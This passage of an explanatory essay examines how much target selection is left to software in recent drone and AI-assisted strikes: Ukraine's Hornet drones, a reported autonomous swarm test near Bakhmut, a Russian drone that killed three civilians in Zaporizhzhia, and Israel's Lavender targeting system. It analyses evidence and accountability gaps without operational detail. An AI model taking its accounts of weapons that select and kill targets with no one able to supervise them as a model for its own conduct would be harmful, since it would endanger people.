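One such drone, the Hornet, is made by the American company Perennial Autonomy and can fly more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, as Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. The same source said that most of the strikes used AI for guidance and targeting. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet can recognize a Russian lorry or armoured vehicle and select it as a target without a link to its pilot.

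The Ukrainian ministry insists that a human still makes the decision to strike. This is compatible with Barros's description if the decision means sending a Hornet towards a supply road with instructions to hit military lorries. The software would then select which lorry, and therefore which driver, to hit.

This ambiguity matters more than anything still unknown about Libya because of the numbers involved. If a person marks each lorry, the Hornet is a long-range version of last-mile autonomy. If not, Ukraine may have let software choose particular targets thousands of times in one summer. Russian comments don't help much. A security source told the state news agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes while some remain under active control, which describes how they navigate but not how their targets are chosen.

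### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported a test in which people apparently had no part in choosing the target. The test took place in about mid-2024, near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy had described it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched a set area for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the operators had no connection to the drones and received no video. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

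If one drone hit each of these, nobody has publicly accounted for the other seven. They may have crashed, run out of power or hit something that the piloted drones missed.

The mission was least restricted in what the drones could attack. Kokhanovskyy said they would kill everything they saw, so the operators relied almost entirely on choosing an area without civilians. The law protects soldiers who are trying to surrender, but one in that area would have had no way to stop the attack. The mission was still limited because there were only ten drones, each could attack only once, and none could stay in the air for long.

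The government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that such an attack may leave little forensic evidence, since it produces no operator log or video feed. Kokhanovskyy co-owns a drone company, so he benefits from seeming ahead of competitors. But Ukraine reportedly forbids AI to make the final choice when the target is a person, so he also had a reason to keep quiet.

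Kokhanovskyy said this restriction had kept the project from going further. One academic inferred that keeping humans in the loop must have proved militarily more effective, which is possible, but a legal ban would explain the lack of follow-up just as well. Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rules. By the end of July, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov had said that Ukraine was testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths.

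### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones approached a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One failed to get round a nearby building, hit its wall and exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpiy, died.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from the New York Times investigation of the strike. The drones transmitted no radio signals and carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna doesn't prove that software chose the target, because a drone could also fly a pre-programmed route to a fixed point.

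Better evidence came from an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian specialists could read its contents. They said they found images of the terrain for navigation, and code showing which objects the software had been trained to recognize and attack, including propane tanks.

The journalists saw these computers in two drones that had failed to explode in other attacks. They did not publish any picture of wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians. The findings also come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed them, according to Outlook India (2026). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Times that, if the findings are correct, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. There is good evidence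 that Russia is testing these drones, and it is reasonable to infer from the other drones that the fatal one was heading for a propane tank it had selected autonomously.

Accounts differ on how much of the targeting was left to the software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that the operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station. If so, a person chose the location to within perhaps a few dozen metres, and the software chose only which object to hit there. That is about as precise as an air force's order to strike a named building. Hindustan Times reports that operators sent the drone to an area without designating any target, which would have left more of the choice to the software.

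Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in the opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", so it is unclear who intended the deaths. But the three people died because the drone failed to clear a building, which could also happen to a piloted drone or a cruise missile. Someone had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, which endangered civilians whichever tank the software targeted. The missing link added to the danger because nobody could call off the drone when it went off course, whereas the operator of a Patriot battery can abort an interceptor in flight.

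### Who set what

The table gives the most likely answer in each case. The entries on time are partly inferred from how quickly small drones run out of power.

| Case | Area | Time | Kind of target | Particular target | End of mission | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Operators | Operators, within battery life | Unknown | Disputed: software or operators | Explosion | Weak: one confidential source, Turkish denials |
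| Last-mile autonomy, both sides in Ukraine | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Explosion or a lost lock | Strong on how it works, weak on how fast it is growing |
| Hornet, 2026 | Mission planners | Planners, within the drone's range | Planners, by designating equipment | Software, according to Barros; official wording is ambiguous | Explosion | Moderate: one analyst, one unnamed source, the ministry's account of similar drones |
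| Test near Bakhmut, 2024 | Operators | Operators, within battery life | Almost anything the software recognized | Software | Explosion or an empty battery | Weak: the maker's word |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Operators, who chose the petrol station | Operators, within battery life | Developers, through training | Software, among objects at the station | Explosion | Good for this type of drone, indirect for the one that killed |

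People had less of a role in choosing the particular target at Zaporizhzhia, in the Bakhmut test if it happened as described, and probably in many Hornet strikes. In all these cases, they still set the area, the duration and the kind of target beforehand, although near Bakhmut they hardly narrowed the kind of target. None of the five cases shows a weapon with an unlimited goal.

The ICRC's 2021 description is no longer fully accurate. These weapons still operate for limited periods, but the Russian drone attacked a petrol station in a city with nobody able to supervise it, and the Bakhmut drones were used to hunt people.

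Physical limits already bound these drones' missions, so their use doesn't show that commanders under pressure prefer bounded missions. A drone that destroys itself can attack only once, and its battery would end the flight whatever its instructions were. An agent working on computer networks has no such physical limits. These wars show that armies will give up choosing each target when jamming makes the choice difficult, but not yet whether they would give up the other limits too.

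The limit on the kind of target is also easy to change, because it is set by what the software has learned to recognize. Small Wars Journal warns that a week after an army receives a weapon, an update can greatly expand what it does, while military rules and purchasing are still designed for weapons that stay the same. A developer could add buses to the list of targets without any change visible to an outsider.

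### Cases that leave no trace

Investigators could read the Russian target list only because some drones had failed to explode and their computers were not encrypted. If Russia corrects both faults, the next such strike may look like any other. Kallenborn expects properly working autonomous weapons to look ordinary. Some states at the Geneva talks want a treaty that would allow last-mile autonomy but ban machines from choosing targets. Such a treaty would depend heavily on evidence like the target list.

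Published videos overrepresent successful strikes. France 24 examined 13 videos of drone strikes that Ukrainian units had posted, and nine showed attacks more than 80 kilometres from the front. Units choose which videos to post, and they have little reason to post one of a strike on a civilian lorry. A drone that has lost its link can't send back video of the end of its flight, so the most independent drones are the least likely to appear. If 5,000 Hornet drones chose their own targets and 1% chose wrongly, there would be 50 mistaken strikes, and the public might not hear of any of them.

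Governments also bias the public record. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing Russian autonomous weapons that contain Western chips, and in describing its own drones as under human control. Russia says little about its tests. Manufacturers exaggerate what their software can do, which would make autonomous targeting look more common than it is. The record probably has more missing cases than false ones, because its best-documented case came to light through dud drones and an unlocked computer.

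### Targets that people approve

Some military AI recommends targets for people to approve but does not control weapons. The best-known examples are Israel's systems in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At one stage it had reportedly marked up to 37,000 people. A separate system, The Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 Gaza war, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

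The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, even though a sample had shown that about 10% of the names were wrong. At that pace, ten officers could get through 37,000 names in about 21 hours. At ten minutes a name, they would need about 77 eight-hour days. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people marked by mistake, and checking that a person was male would catch almost none of the errors involving men.

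The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outlook India reports that the military also says analysts identify the targets, authorized officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. The accounts it disputes are anonymous, but they are detailed and come from six officers. Both sides agree that a human approved each target, but they disagree about how effective a check that approval was.

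One officer told +972 that on days with too few targets, they lowered the Lavender rating at which a person counted as a target, because superiors kept demanding more. If that is accurate, it is the closest any of these wars has come to an open-ended objective, though it was the commanders' objective, not the software's. The officers also said that strikes on junior militants could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians each. The military replied that it assesses every target individually.

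The United States used AI-assisted targeting in its 2026 war with Iran, according to Small Wars Journal. The software may help to detect, identify or rank targets, and a human usually makes the final decision. To judge how well this worked, outsiders would need to know how many targets the software proposed, how long people spent reviewing each one and how many they rejected.

It has also not been publicly established whether AI played any part in selecting the school that was struck in the Iranian city of Minab. An outdated entry in a target database could cause such a strike without any AI, and software that ranks targets from the same database could pass the error on more quickly. To tell which happened, investigators would need the target's file, which would show when someone last checked the building's use and whether any software had recommended it as a target.
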